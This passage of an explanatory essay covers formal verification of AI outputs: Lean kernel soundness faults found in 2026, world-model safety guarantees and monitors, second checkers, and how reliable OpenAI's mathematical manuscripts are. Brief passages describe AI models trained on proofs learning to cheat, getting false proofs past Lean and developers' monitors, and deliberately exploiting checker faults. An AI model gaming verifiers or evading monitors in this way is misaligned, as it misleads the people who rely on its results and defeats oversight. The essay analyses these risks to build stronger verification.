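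The other fault was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that Lean programs use for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime adds 24 to n, keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2⁶⁴, and reserves that many bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, it reserves only 23 bytes. It may then read far more data into that space, overwriting adjacent memory. According to kirancodes, the fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was pending.

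The theorem is about two functions as Lean defines them, so neither fault refutes it. But a user who opens a ZIP file also depends on the parser, and any running Lean program depends on the runtime, which is part of its trusted base. De Moura argues that components form a correct whole when each is proved correct against a shared specification. The parser had no specification, so this argument did not apply to lean-zip as a whole.

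Checking an AI agent's actions one by one can leave a similar gap. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. In that study, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's old booking, which is allowed, and then be blocked from making the new one. The customer then has no booking, even though every action that took effect was allowed.

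### Proofs about a model of the world

A claim that an AI-controlled car will stop in time depends on the road as well as the software. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to prove such claims in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
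- A verifier checks a proof that, according to the world model, the AI system meets the specification.

Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, and the world model assumes that braking reduces its speed by at least 5 metres per second every second. The car then stops within 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If its software always brakes when an obstacle is 50 metres ahead, the verifier can accept the claim that the car stops in time.

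On ice, braking might reduce the speed by only 2 metres per second every second, so the car would need 100 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle. The proof contains no mistake, but it does not cover icy roads. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that a verified program can also act unsafely when its information about the current situation is wrong. If a faulty sensor shows 20 metres per second when the real speed is 30, the car needs 90 metres even on a dry road.

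Critics object that nobody can prove the world model correct. The model is a premise of the proof, and only observation can show whether the real world matches it. Observations cover finitely many cases, so the support for the model remains empirical however rigorous the proof is. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists "You can't get a good enough world model" first among the main objections.

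One answer is that the model need not be exact, as long as it allows for everything that could happen. If the car's world model assumes only that braking reduces the speed by at least 2 metres per second every second, the verifier will require the car to brake at least 100 metres from an obstacle. The proof then covers both dry and icy roads. But a model that allows for complete brake failure is too cautious, because the verifier can then pass only a car that stays parked.

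The dispute is about whether a model can be broad enough to include reality and still narrow enough to permit useful behaviour. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that such models are feasible "risible". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models among its research directions but says they "remain challenging to construct". The answer probably varies by system. Engineers can measure how well brakes work on ice, but it is much harder to put firm limits on how millions of people will respond to an AI system's advice.

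Defenders also propose comparing the model with the world while the system runs. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes monitors that check whether new observations fit the world model, and systems in which a backup controller supports the main one. The same commenter objects that a real guarantee would make such monitoring pointless. However, the guarantee depends on the model being right, and a monitor can sometimes detect that it is wrong. It may do so too late, since the car's monitor may detect that a road is icy only when the car brakes.

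*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models from experience and measure how far those models differ from reality. If developers estimate this difference from past data, the guarantee is partly statistical and may fail when circumstances change.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will definitely succeed or that it would address every risk from AI. One commenter on the reply rejects most of the proposal but thinks it could still help make software more secure.

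### Where the programme stands

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the main programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI. The programme's original plan, published in early 2024, was to demonstrate AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees in important industries, and to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

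By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI models, shortly before applications closed, and moved £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop in specialised models.

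Ammann, who now directs the programme, concluded in a new plan published in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The plan puts more emphasis on making society resilient. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The programme is due to end in late 2027. It still aims to reach physical systems such as energy networks and medical devices as the tools improve.

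There is good evidence that verification can work in cybersecurity. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. Engineers also design most of what a firewall deals with, so they can model it more accurately than a road or an economy. They still have to model the right parts, as the fault in Lean's runtime shows.

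Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must understand and check. The programme therefore also funds work on tools that reveal hidden assumptions and unusual cases. It has no method for proving that a world model matches reality.

### Proof of compliance with a published rule

A developer can reduce the gap by promising less. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose *proof-carrying output*, in which an AI system supplies a proof that its answer follows a published rule. A named authority, such as a tax office, writes the rule as a test φ that always gives a definite result. An output y complies for input x if

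φ(x, y) = 1.

Suppose a tax office publishes the rule that people pay 20 per cent of any income above £10,000. A person signs a form stating an income of £30,000, and an AI system calculates a tax of £4,000. A proof checker can confirm that £4,000 follows from the rule and the stated income. If the person earned £50,000, the correct tax would be £8,000, but the checker would still accept £4,000 because the proof uses the income on the form. The checker would also accept £4,000 if the tax office had published the wrong threshold by mistake.

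Avni and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish that the inputs are authentic or that the rule is correct, and that it does not cover free-form prose. They tested it on tax calculations, the behaviour of self-driving vehicles and the transparency of recommendations.

The proposal also makes errors easier to trace later. Before acting on an answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the checker. The record goes into a ledger whose entries nobody can alter, and its contents stay private until an audit. If the tax turns out to be wrong, an auditor can compare the recorded income with the person's real income, and the published rule with the law.

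## What the guarantee itself depends on

The argument that a verifier passes only outputs that meet the specification depends on assumptions. For the multiplying verifier, these are that the program multiplies exactly and that the computer runs it as written. The argument for a proof checker depends on many more, and in the summer of 2026 several of them turned out to be false.

Kang and Kim point out that "this verifier is sound" is itself a Π₁ claim, because it covers every input the verifier could receive. A clean record therefore doesn't prove that a proof checker is sound, just as passing two million tests doesn't prove that the two-button program is correct.

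For a theorem checked in Lean, the trusted base includes at least the following:

- The logic must not prove false statements.
- The *kernel*, the part of a proof assistant that decides whether each proof follows the rules, must apply those rules correctly. Other parts, such as the tools that search for proofs, can make mistakes without causing a false pass, because the kernel checks their results.
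- The runtime and the arithmetic library must manage memory and calculate correctly while the kernel runs.
- The compiler that produced the kernel must have translated it correctly, and the hardware must execute the result.

Faults can occur outside the logic, in the software libraries and hardware that a verifier relies on. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) warns that GMP, a widely used library for large numbers, has errors in versions before 6.3.0 that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases used GMP 6.1.2 until August 2026. In a hardware attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents.

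Users can also enlarge the trusted base without noticing. Lean has a shortcut that runs compiled code and adds the result to the proof as an axiom, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a string function whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition. The security company used this mismatch to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel worked correctly. Lean lists the extra axiom when a user asks which axioms a theorem depends on, but a user who only looks for the tick marks would miss it.

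### Why a theory cannot prove its own consistency

A theory is *inconsistent* if it proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a checker for an inconsistent theory could accept a proof of any statement. People who look for faults in a proof checker try to get it to accept a proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition, because they could then prove any theorem from it.

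It would be reassuring if a theory could prove that it is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for every consistent theory T that contains enough arithmetic and has axioms a program can list. The proof uses a sentence G that amounts to "T does not prove G":

1. Suppose T proves G. The proof is a finite text, so T can confirm that it exists. T then also proves "T proves G", which contradicts G, so T is inconsistent.
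2. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G. Step 1 uses only simple facts about finite texts, so T can prove this conditional statement too.
3. "T does not prove G" is just what G states. If T could prove its own consistency, it could combine that with step 2 to prove G, and by step 1 it would be inconsistent.

A proof of this kind would have been worth little anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including the statement that it is consistent.

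A stronger theory can prove that T is consistent, but then the stronger theory's own consistency is in question. Broekhoff (2025) cites such a result for Lean, whose logic is consistent if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent when one also assumes that certain very large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals, exist. Most set theorists believe the axioms do remain consistent, but they believe this because of long experience with them, not because of a proof from weaker axioms.

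Kang and Kim note that if T is consistent, any Π₁ claim it proves is true. Suppose T proves that the two-button program never reaches 0, but some sequence of presses does reach 0. Then T could also prove that the program reaches 0, by working through that sequence press by press, so T would be inconsistent.

A consistent logic can still prove false claims such as "this program halts". Suppose we add the axiom "T is inconsistent" to a consistent theory T. The new theory is still consistent, because otherwise T could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the new theory proves that a program searching for a contradiction in T will eventually halt, which is false. A user who relies on proofs of this kind therefore has to assume that the logic proves only true statements.

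### Verifying the verifier

A second program could check the first, but it may also contain errors and so need a checker of its own. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, calls this an infinite regress of verifiers and concludes that nobody can fully guarantee correctness, only make it more and more probable. Having a verifier check itself doesn't help, because an error in the verifier may cause it to report that it is correct.

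Yampolskiy is right that certainty is out of reach, but the regress doesn't determine how much doubt remains. A good check lets us rely on something smaller or better understood instead of something large and untested. Kang and Kim make a similar point about proofs of program safety. With proofs, trust in all the programs depends on the consistency of one theory, which people can study for decades, rather than on a new unproved claim about all the runs of each program.

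One way to reduce the doubt is to keep the kernel small. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) describes an approach that the computer scientist Robin Milner pioneered in a system called LCF. LCF treats "theorem" as a protected type of data, and only the kernel's functions can create an object of that type. Users can write any program to construct proofs, but the program can obtain a theorem only by calling those functions, so a bug in the program can't produce a false theorem. The kernel of HOL Light, which follows this approach, is about 500 lines long, short enough for one person to study line by line.

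Another way is to prove the checker correct. Myreen (2019), in *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification*, presents a proof of this kind for Milawa, a theorem prover with a kernel of about 2,000 lines in the language Lisp. The kernel runs on a Lisp system of about 7,000 processor instructions, which also has a correctness proof. The layers fit together as follows:

- Milawa's rules of inference prove only statements that are true in its logic.
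- The kernel accepts only what follows from those rules.
- The processor instructions run the Lisp program as the definition of Lisp requires.

Together these show that the machine code accepts only true statements, as long as the processor matches its mathematical model. A user still has to trust that model, the real hardware and the proof assistant that checked the correctness proof, but no longer has to trust the kernel's code or the Lisp system. Candle, a more recent checker, has a similar proof for the logic of HOL Light.

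Lean has no complete proof of this kind yet. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents lean4lean, a second checker for Lean's logic that is also a Lean program, with the aim of proving it correct in Lean. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the proof only has to show that the program follows Lean's rules, and not that the rules are consistent. There is some circularity, since a faulty kernel might accept a faulty correctness proof, but a different checker can recheck the proof. The work has already exposed one soundness fault. In 2026 it was still unfinished, and one of the missing parts was the treatment of *nested inductive types*, which are data types defined in terms of collections of themselves. (For example, a folder is a list of items, each of which may be another folder.)

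### The faults of 2026

Broekhoff's slides report that nobody had found a soundness fault in the kernel of Lean 3, released in 2017. Lean 4 added several features to the kernel, and by 2026 AI models had become good at finding faults. People using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven in Rocq, another major proof assistant. Most of the publicly documented Lean faults were found within about a month.

Patrick Hulin found the first of them with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the fault let a malicious *metaprogram* make the kernel accept any theorem. A metaprogram is code inside a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file, usually to help construct proofs. The fault gave attackers little new ability, because the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. For checking proofs from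 untrusted sources, the Lean project recommends a tool called comparator, which the fault did not affect. Comparator runs the untrusted file in isolation, exports the resulting proof as plain data and has the kernel check that data separately.

The next fault did. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

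Lean accepted the disproof because of a fault in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, explained the fault in a postmortem quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel converts such types to a simpler form, and the conversion dropped some parts of the original definition before the kernel had checked them. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later.

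The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but the version Kumar used had an unrelated fault, and the disproof exploited both that fault and the kernel's. Somebody else had reported the nanoda fault, and its fix was about a week old. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

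Lean's developers then reviewed the kernel more widely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five soundness faults, including the two from July. Two of the five affected people who used comparator without an external checker. On 21 August, version 4.33.1 fixed three more, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had found them with the company's internal models:

- The kernel remembered which expressions it had found to be equal, and inferred further equalities from these. Its answer to the same question could therefore depend on what it had checked earlier, while other parts of the kernel relied on the answer never changing.
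- A test for whether an expression was a proposition answered "no" for some malformed expressions when it should have rejected them, so the kernel skipped a later check.
- The runtime counts how many references there are to each object in memory. The 32-bit counter could run past its maximum and start again, as in the 32-bit multiplying program, and the program could then use memory it had already released.

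The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that all three need a deliberately constructed input. Mathematicians who check their own work are therefore very unlikely to encounter them. The risk is greater when the proofs come from an AI system that benefits from having them accepted.

### How much belongs in the kernel

The false disproof revived an old argument about how large kernels should be. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, discussed it in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He pointed out that Isabelle had had soundness bugs too.

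Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types and for evaluating recursive functions. Systems such as Isabelle and HOL Light build these features from a simpler logic, using code outside the kernel. If that code has a mistake, the kernel rejects the resulting proof, so the user loses some time but does not get a false theorem. Two of the faults above, the nested types and the changing equalities, allowed a proof of False through the rules for inductive types, so a kernel without those rules would have avoided both routes.

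Supporters of larger kernels have practical reasons for them. Lean keeps each proof as a *proof object*, data that another program can check later. Unless the kernel can evaluate expressions itself, a proof that involves a long calculation has to record every step, and the object can become enormous. Many Lean and Rocq users also want their proofs to contain programs they can run. HOL Light's kernel normally produces theorems without keeping their proofs, so compact proof objects matter less. However, an independent checker has nothing to recheck unless the user asks for the proof to be recorded.

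De Moura defended Lean by arguing that the Collatz fault was a mistake in the program, not a flaw in the underlying theory. That is true, but it doesn't answer the argument for a smaller kernel, which is that a program with fewer rules has fewer places for such mistakes. He also argued that checking with a second kernel still works, since the disproof needed a different fault in each of two programs. This is a stronger point, because only systems that keep their proofs make such checking easy. The GMP errors and the runtime counter were also unrelated to which rules the kernel contained.

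### Second checkers and their shared errors

The release notes and de Moura's postmortem show how two other checkers fared on four of the faults:

| Fault in the official checker | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parts of nested types | Did not share it, but an old version passed the same disproof through another fault | Shared it |
| Equality answers that could change | Caught the known exploits | Not stated |
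| Faulty test for propositions | Accepted the same false proof | Believed not to share it |
| Runtime counter | Unaffected | Not stated |

Checkers can share a fault because they share code or a design. Lean4lean's code for inductive types is ported from the official kernel, so it has the same mistake about nested types. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, part of a site that tests Lean checkers against each other, warns that the two probably share other bugs. Lean4lean also runs on Lean's runtime, which may expose it to faults like the one in the counter. Nanoda is written in a different language and does not use that runtime, but it still accepted the false proof that exploited the test for propositions.

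Even checkers with no faults in common can pass the same false proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that someone could put material that exploits a fault in nanoda exactly where a fault in the official kernel leaves it unchecked. The two faults would rarely affect the same proof by chance, but a prover that knows about both can combine them on purpose. Running two checkers still makes the prover's task harder, as long as the user keeps both up to date.

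A checker's test record is weak evidence about such provers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* reports on an experimental version of nanoda that rejected all 49 bad proofs in the site's collection and accepted 100 of 102 good ones. The bad proofs aren't a random sample, because people choose such tests to cover mistakes they have already thought of. Even if they were, 49 rejections would still leave a false-pass rate of up to 6 per cent by the 3/n rule.

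*Lean4Lean* gives the same reason for doubting that ordinary testing will find soundness bugs. These bugs tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong, and so wrote no test. An adversarial search can be run without knowing in advance where to look, and it has clearly found a fault if the checker accepts a proof of False. An AI model can therefore look for faults with the same loop that finds ordinary proofs, though a search that finds none doesn't show that the checker is sound.

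Lean's developers have also added checks to catch faults nobody has found yet. The kernel generates rules for reasoning about each inductive type, and it now checks these rules instead of assuming they are correct. A new tool by Joachim Breitner, lean-inductive-models, translates inductive types into simpler ones. It caught both known exploits of the changing equalities.

### A bet on human readers

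People who looked at the Collatz disproof soon saw that it was a cheat, and so did Claude when asked to review it. In 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether a flawed proof would go undetected for longer. One of them expects that, within a year, someone will post an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, and that at least two experienced Lean programmers will discuss it publicly for 48 hours or more before anyone finds the flaw. The flaw may be a fault in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

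The specialist who bet that this will happen points to the money going into training AI models on mathematical proofs. This kind of training regularly produces models that cheat, and a model that has learned to get false proofs past both Lean and the developers' monitors may also fool people. It is easy to write code that readers misunderstand, and attacks like Rowhammer show that a system can fail in ways its designers never considered.

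The other specialist, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more soundness faults and more cheating, but doubts that a cheat would survive 48 hours of expert attention. To pass comparator, a proof must exist as a file of plain data, which investigators can load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine without running any of the prover's code. Tricks tend to fail when someone examines them in a different way. For example, if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof back out as ordinary Lean source, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. The main worry on this side of the bet is that a small trick would be much harder to find in 100 million lines.

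Proofs are already approaching that size. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Someone reading one line per second, eight hours a day, would need about 450 days to finish it.

The sceptic seems right that cheating is unlikely to succeed on famous problems, where experts are already suspicious and have good tools. But the bet covers only proofs that attract experts. If an AI system proves that a company's firewall blocks a certain kind of traffic, two experienced Lean programmers are unlikely to spend two days checking the proof, and a false pass could go unnoticed for years.

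### What doubt about the checker does to a pass

Suppose a user is 99 per cent confident that a checker is sound. If it is unsound, 20 per cent of false outputs pass. In either case, half of the true outputs pass. From the user's point of view, the probability that a false output passes is then

0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002.

A pass multiplies the odds that an output is true by 0.5/0.002, or 250. This raises the probability of a claim from 0.5 to about 0.996, so doubt about the checker's soundness hardly matters there. For a surprising claim, the probability rises from 0.01 to only about 0.72. Both probabilities would rise to 1 if the checker were certain to be sound.

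A surprising pass should also make the user trust the checker less. The user's doubt about the checker rises from 1 per cent to about 29 per cent, because the case in which the checker is unsound contributes that share of the total probability that the surprising claim passes. If the checker accepts a proof of False, doubt about the trusted base rises to practically 100 per cent, which is why nobody concludes that False is true.

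The 20 per cent figure applies to provers that run into a fault by accident. A prover that knows about a fault may be able to get any false output passed. If the user assumes that an unsound checker would pass every false output, a pass multiplies the odds by only 50, and the probability of the surprising claim rises to about 0.34.

How much a second checker helps depends on how often the two make the same mistake. In the table, the second checker is assumed to pass every true output that the first passes. In the middle column, it also passes a quarter of the false outputs that the first passes. In the last column, it is as reliable as the first, and its errors are independent of the first checker's.

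| Probability before the check | One checker | Second checker passes a quarter of the first's false passes | Second checker with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.999 | Over 0.9999 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.992 |

Nanoda shared one of the four faults in the earlier table, which would suggest that checkers share a quarter of their faults. If the Collatz disproof also counts, the share is a half, and the probability that the surprising claim is true reaches only 0.83. Four faults are too few for a reliable estimate, and all of them were found by people or AI models that were looking for faults. The last column is too optimistic for checkers that implement the same complicated rules.

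When there are many outputs, a chance that the checker is unsound also differs from an ordinary error rate. If a learned grader passes 0.2 per cent of false proofs, and its errors are independent, about two of every 1,000 false proofs will get through. With the checker in this example, there is a 99 per cent chance that none get through and a 1 per cent chance that about 200 do. The average is the same, but the errors come together, and users can't tell the false passes from the true ones until someone discovers the fault. Once developers have fixed the checker, users can work out which verdicts to withdraw by running the proofs again, but only if they kept the proofs as well as the verdicts.

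## Outputs that no verifier can check

Some outputs never pass a sound verifier because nobody can put them to the test. Suppose a town council asks an AI system about an old bridge, and the system makes six claims:

1. According to the drawings, the main beam carries at most 400 kilonewtons.
2. No way of filling the bridge with cars and lorries would overload a joint.
3. The steel is as strong as the drawings state.
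4. The bridge will still be open in 2050.
5. The council should repair the bridge instead of replacing it.
6. The system has found no sign of any other defect.

Each claim goes unchecked for a different reason, and only some of the reasons are obstacles of principle.

The first claim lacks only a certificate. The council can't check it from the figure alone, but it can ask for the calculation. A far larger claim in October 2026 also lacked only a certificate. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics, has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders had nothing to check. A missing certificate makes a claim impossible to check in principle only when the claim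 is true but has no proof in the verifier's system.

The second claim covers too many cases to try. If the bridge has 200 spaces and each can hold a car or a lorry, there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ arrangements. But if extra weight never relieves a joint, an engineer only needs to check the arrangement with lorries everywhere. The time a check takes therefore depends on the method, and it can fall quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Time is usually a practical obstacle, though for some kinds of problem no known method is fast in every case.

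The third claim depends on the steel itself. Kang and Kim argue that no verifier can settle such a claim from axioms and definitions alone, because the answer depends on facts about the world. An engineer can test a sample, and a verifier can check that the reported strength follows from the measurements. That check doesn't establish that the measurements describe the steel in the bridge, and critics raise the same question about whether world models describe reality. A guarantee would therefore always need a premise about the world.

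A verifier cannot check a claim about the future when it is made, though some such claims can be checked later. If an AI system predicts that a bridge will be open in 2050, the outcome will come too late to help a council deciding now. If the system instead gives a 90 per cent chance that the bridge will be open, the outcome will not show whether that figure was right, although the system's record over many forecasts would be evidence.

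The fifth claim is a value judgement. The council could adopt a rule, such as choosing whichever option costs less over fifty years, and a verifier could then check that repair follows from the rule and the estimated costs. But no calculation shows that the council should decide by cost. Philosophers disagree about whether value judgements are true or false. If they are neither, soundness doesn't apply to them.

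The last claim is about what information the system itself has. A developer can read every number in a model, but nobody has defined "found a sign of a defect" in a way that a program could test against those numbers. It is unclear whether such a definition is impossible in principle or just hasn't been found.

### What 400 passes show about 300 other outputs

A verifier's verdicts on some outputs do not show whether unchecked outputs are correct, though users may try to judge them that way. Suppose an AI system produces 700 proofs, and a sound verifier passes 400 and leaves the other 300 unchecked. Any number of those 300, from none to all, could be false.

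Knowing the true-pass rate c would settle the number, because the 700 then contain 400/c correct proofs:

| True-pass rate | Correct proofs in all | Correct proofs among the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 0 |
| 80% | 500 | 100 |
| About 57% | 700 | 300 |

A developer can estimate the rate by giving the verifier proofs she already knows are correct. The estimate applies to the 700 only if their correct proofs are about as easy to check as the ones she used.

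Passes can also be evidence about unchecked outputs, depending on how the developer chose what to check. Suppose she picked 400 of the 700 at random before any checking, and all 400 passed. If four of the 700 were false, the chance that her sample missed all four would be about 3 per cent. She can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most three of the remaining 300 are false.

Now suppose she ran the verifier on all 700, and 400 passed. Those 400 proofs are all correct, but they were selected by passing, so she can no longer use them to estimate how many of the other 300 are false. To extend her trust from checked outputs to unchecked ones, she needs a further premise about how the two groups differ. The simplest is that whether an output got a pass was unrelated to whether it was true.

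### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. They include claimed solutions to many famous open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. If that figure counts one main result per family, about 156 had a Lean proof and 216 did not. Quanta Magazine reports a share of about a third, perhaps because it counts results differently.

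Kang and Kim report that the introduction to OpenAI's repository warned that some unformalised results could have issues. By contrast, in an earlier OpenAI release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model had formalised every argument in Lean.

Errors appeared within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but that figure counts only problems that someone had found and OpenAI had acted on. Some manuscripts run to 170 pages or more, and few people can have read many of them closely.

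At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals. It quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

How common the errors are depends on whether one counts every mistake or only those that overturn a main conclusion. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a tool that uses language models to look for mistakes in proofs. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it was run on, though these may not all come from the October release. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that experts confirmed the mistakes, and that the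 main conclusions survived revision.

Published human work shows the same pattern. According to Quanta Magazine, the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 papers.

Outsiders have confirmed some of the formal part. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects to measure the structure of their proofs. Leech and colleagues report that someone else has replicated the check of one of the most striking results, which is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This function is closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The formal statement of the result is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistranslation.

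Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed, for the release as a whole, that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xie (2026) notes in *What the Machine Invented* that OpenAI's own catalogue of formalisations listed their review status as "unchecked".

A Lean proof may also leave the accompanying paper unchecked. The Hindustan Times describes a study of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The study, led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. If so, the theorem is true, but no verifier has checked the paper's argument.

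### How selection can concentrate the errors

The October manuscripts went through at least two rounds of selection. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. It published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some of these results then received Lean proofs.

In a hypothetical example, the model solves 300 of 4,000 problems correctly and writes a flawed proof for each of the other 3,700. An internal review catches 98 per cent of the flawed proofs and rejects no correct ones. If every proof that passes review is published, 74 of the 374 published proofs are flawed, or about 20 per cent.

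Lean then certifies 156 of the correct results. The remaining 218 include all 74 flawed ones, so their error rate is 34 per cent. This is higher than the rate before certification because certification removes only correct results.

If the model had instead tried only 600 problems and solved the same 300, the same review would have passed six flawed proofs. After Lean certified 156 results, six of the remaining 150 (4 per cent) would be flawed. Someone who saw only the 156 certified results could not tell these two cases apart.

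Sutherland argues that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model did not solve. The list would be most useful if it showed how often the model gave up and how often it offered a flawed proof, because a model that usually gives up creates far fewer chances for a false result to be accepted.

The reliability of the uncertified group also depends on why its members lack Lean proofs. If OpenAI had simply not reached them yet, they might resemble the certified ones. If it tried to formalise them and failed, errors in the proofs may have caused some of the failures. Difficult subjects could also be harder to formalise for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as missing definitions in Lean's library.

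### Auditing a random sample

An audit can replace guesses about selection with evidence. In the invented case of 700 proofs, suppose the developer picks 60 of the 300 unpassed proofs at random and experts find no errors in them. By the 3/n rule, the error rate among the 300 is at most about 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The exact limit is a little lower because the sample is a fifth of the 300 proofs. If 14 of them were false, the chance that a random 60 would include none of the false ones is about 4 per cent, so the developer can rule out 14 or more. Any false proofs must be among the 240 that nobody has read, and the audit doesn't show which ones they are. Up to 13 could be false, which is 5.4 per cent of the 240.

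This limit might be low enough for a mathematician choosing what to read next, but it might not be for someone whose own theorem depends on one of the 240. Lowering it to 1 per cent, or three false proofs, would require auditing 158 of the 300 proofs and finding none false.

The calculation also assumes that the experts catch every error. If they catch only half of the false proofs, 60 reviews provide about as much evidence as 30 perfect ones, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. If the experts do catch every error but find three instead of none, the limit rises to about 12 per cent.

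The sample must be random, too. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts related to his field. Even if a careful review of those 30 found no mistakes, it would not put an upper limit on errors in the manuscripts on geometry or computer science.

Checking these outputs mainly takes experts' time. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Unclear writing can make that review harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found an October manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

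### Training on problems with known answers

Developers would like to rely on AI systems for problems whose answers experts can't check. One proposal is to train a system on easier problems with known answers and hope that it stays reliable on harder ones, which researchers call *easy-to-hard generalisation*. They can test it with hard problems whose answers they know but keep from the system.

Nie and colleagues ran a test of this kind on OSVerify, a verifier with two parts, both built on a language model. A *proposer* searches a solution for possible errors, and a *validator* judges whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if the validator confirms at least one error.

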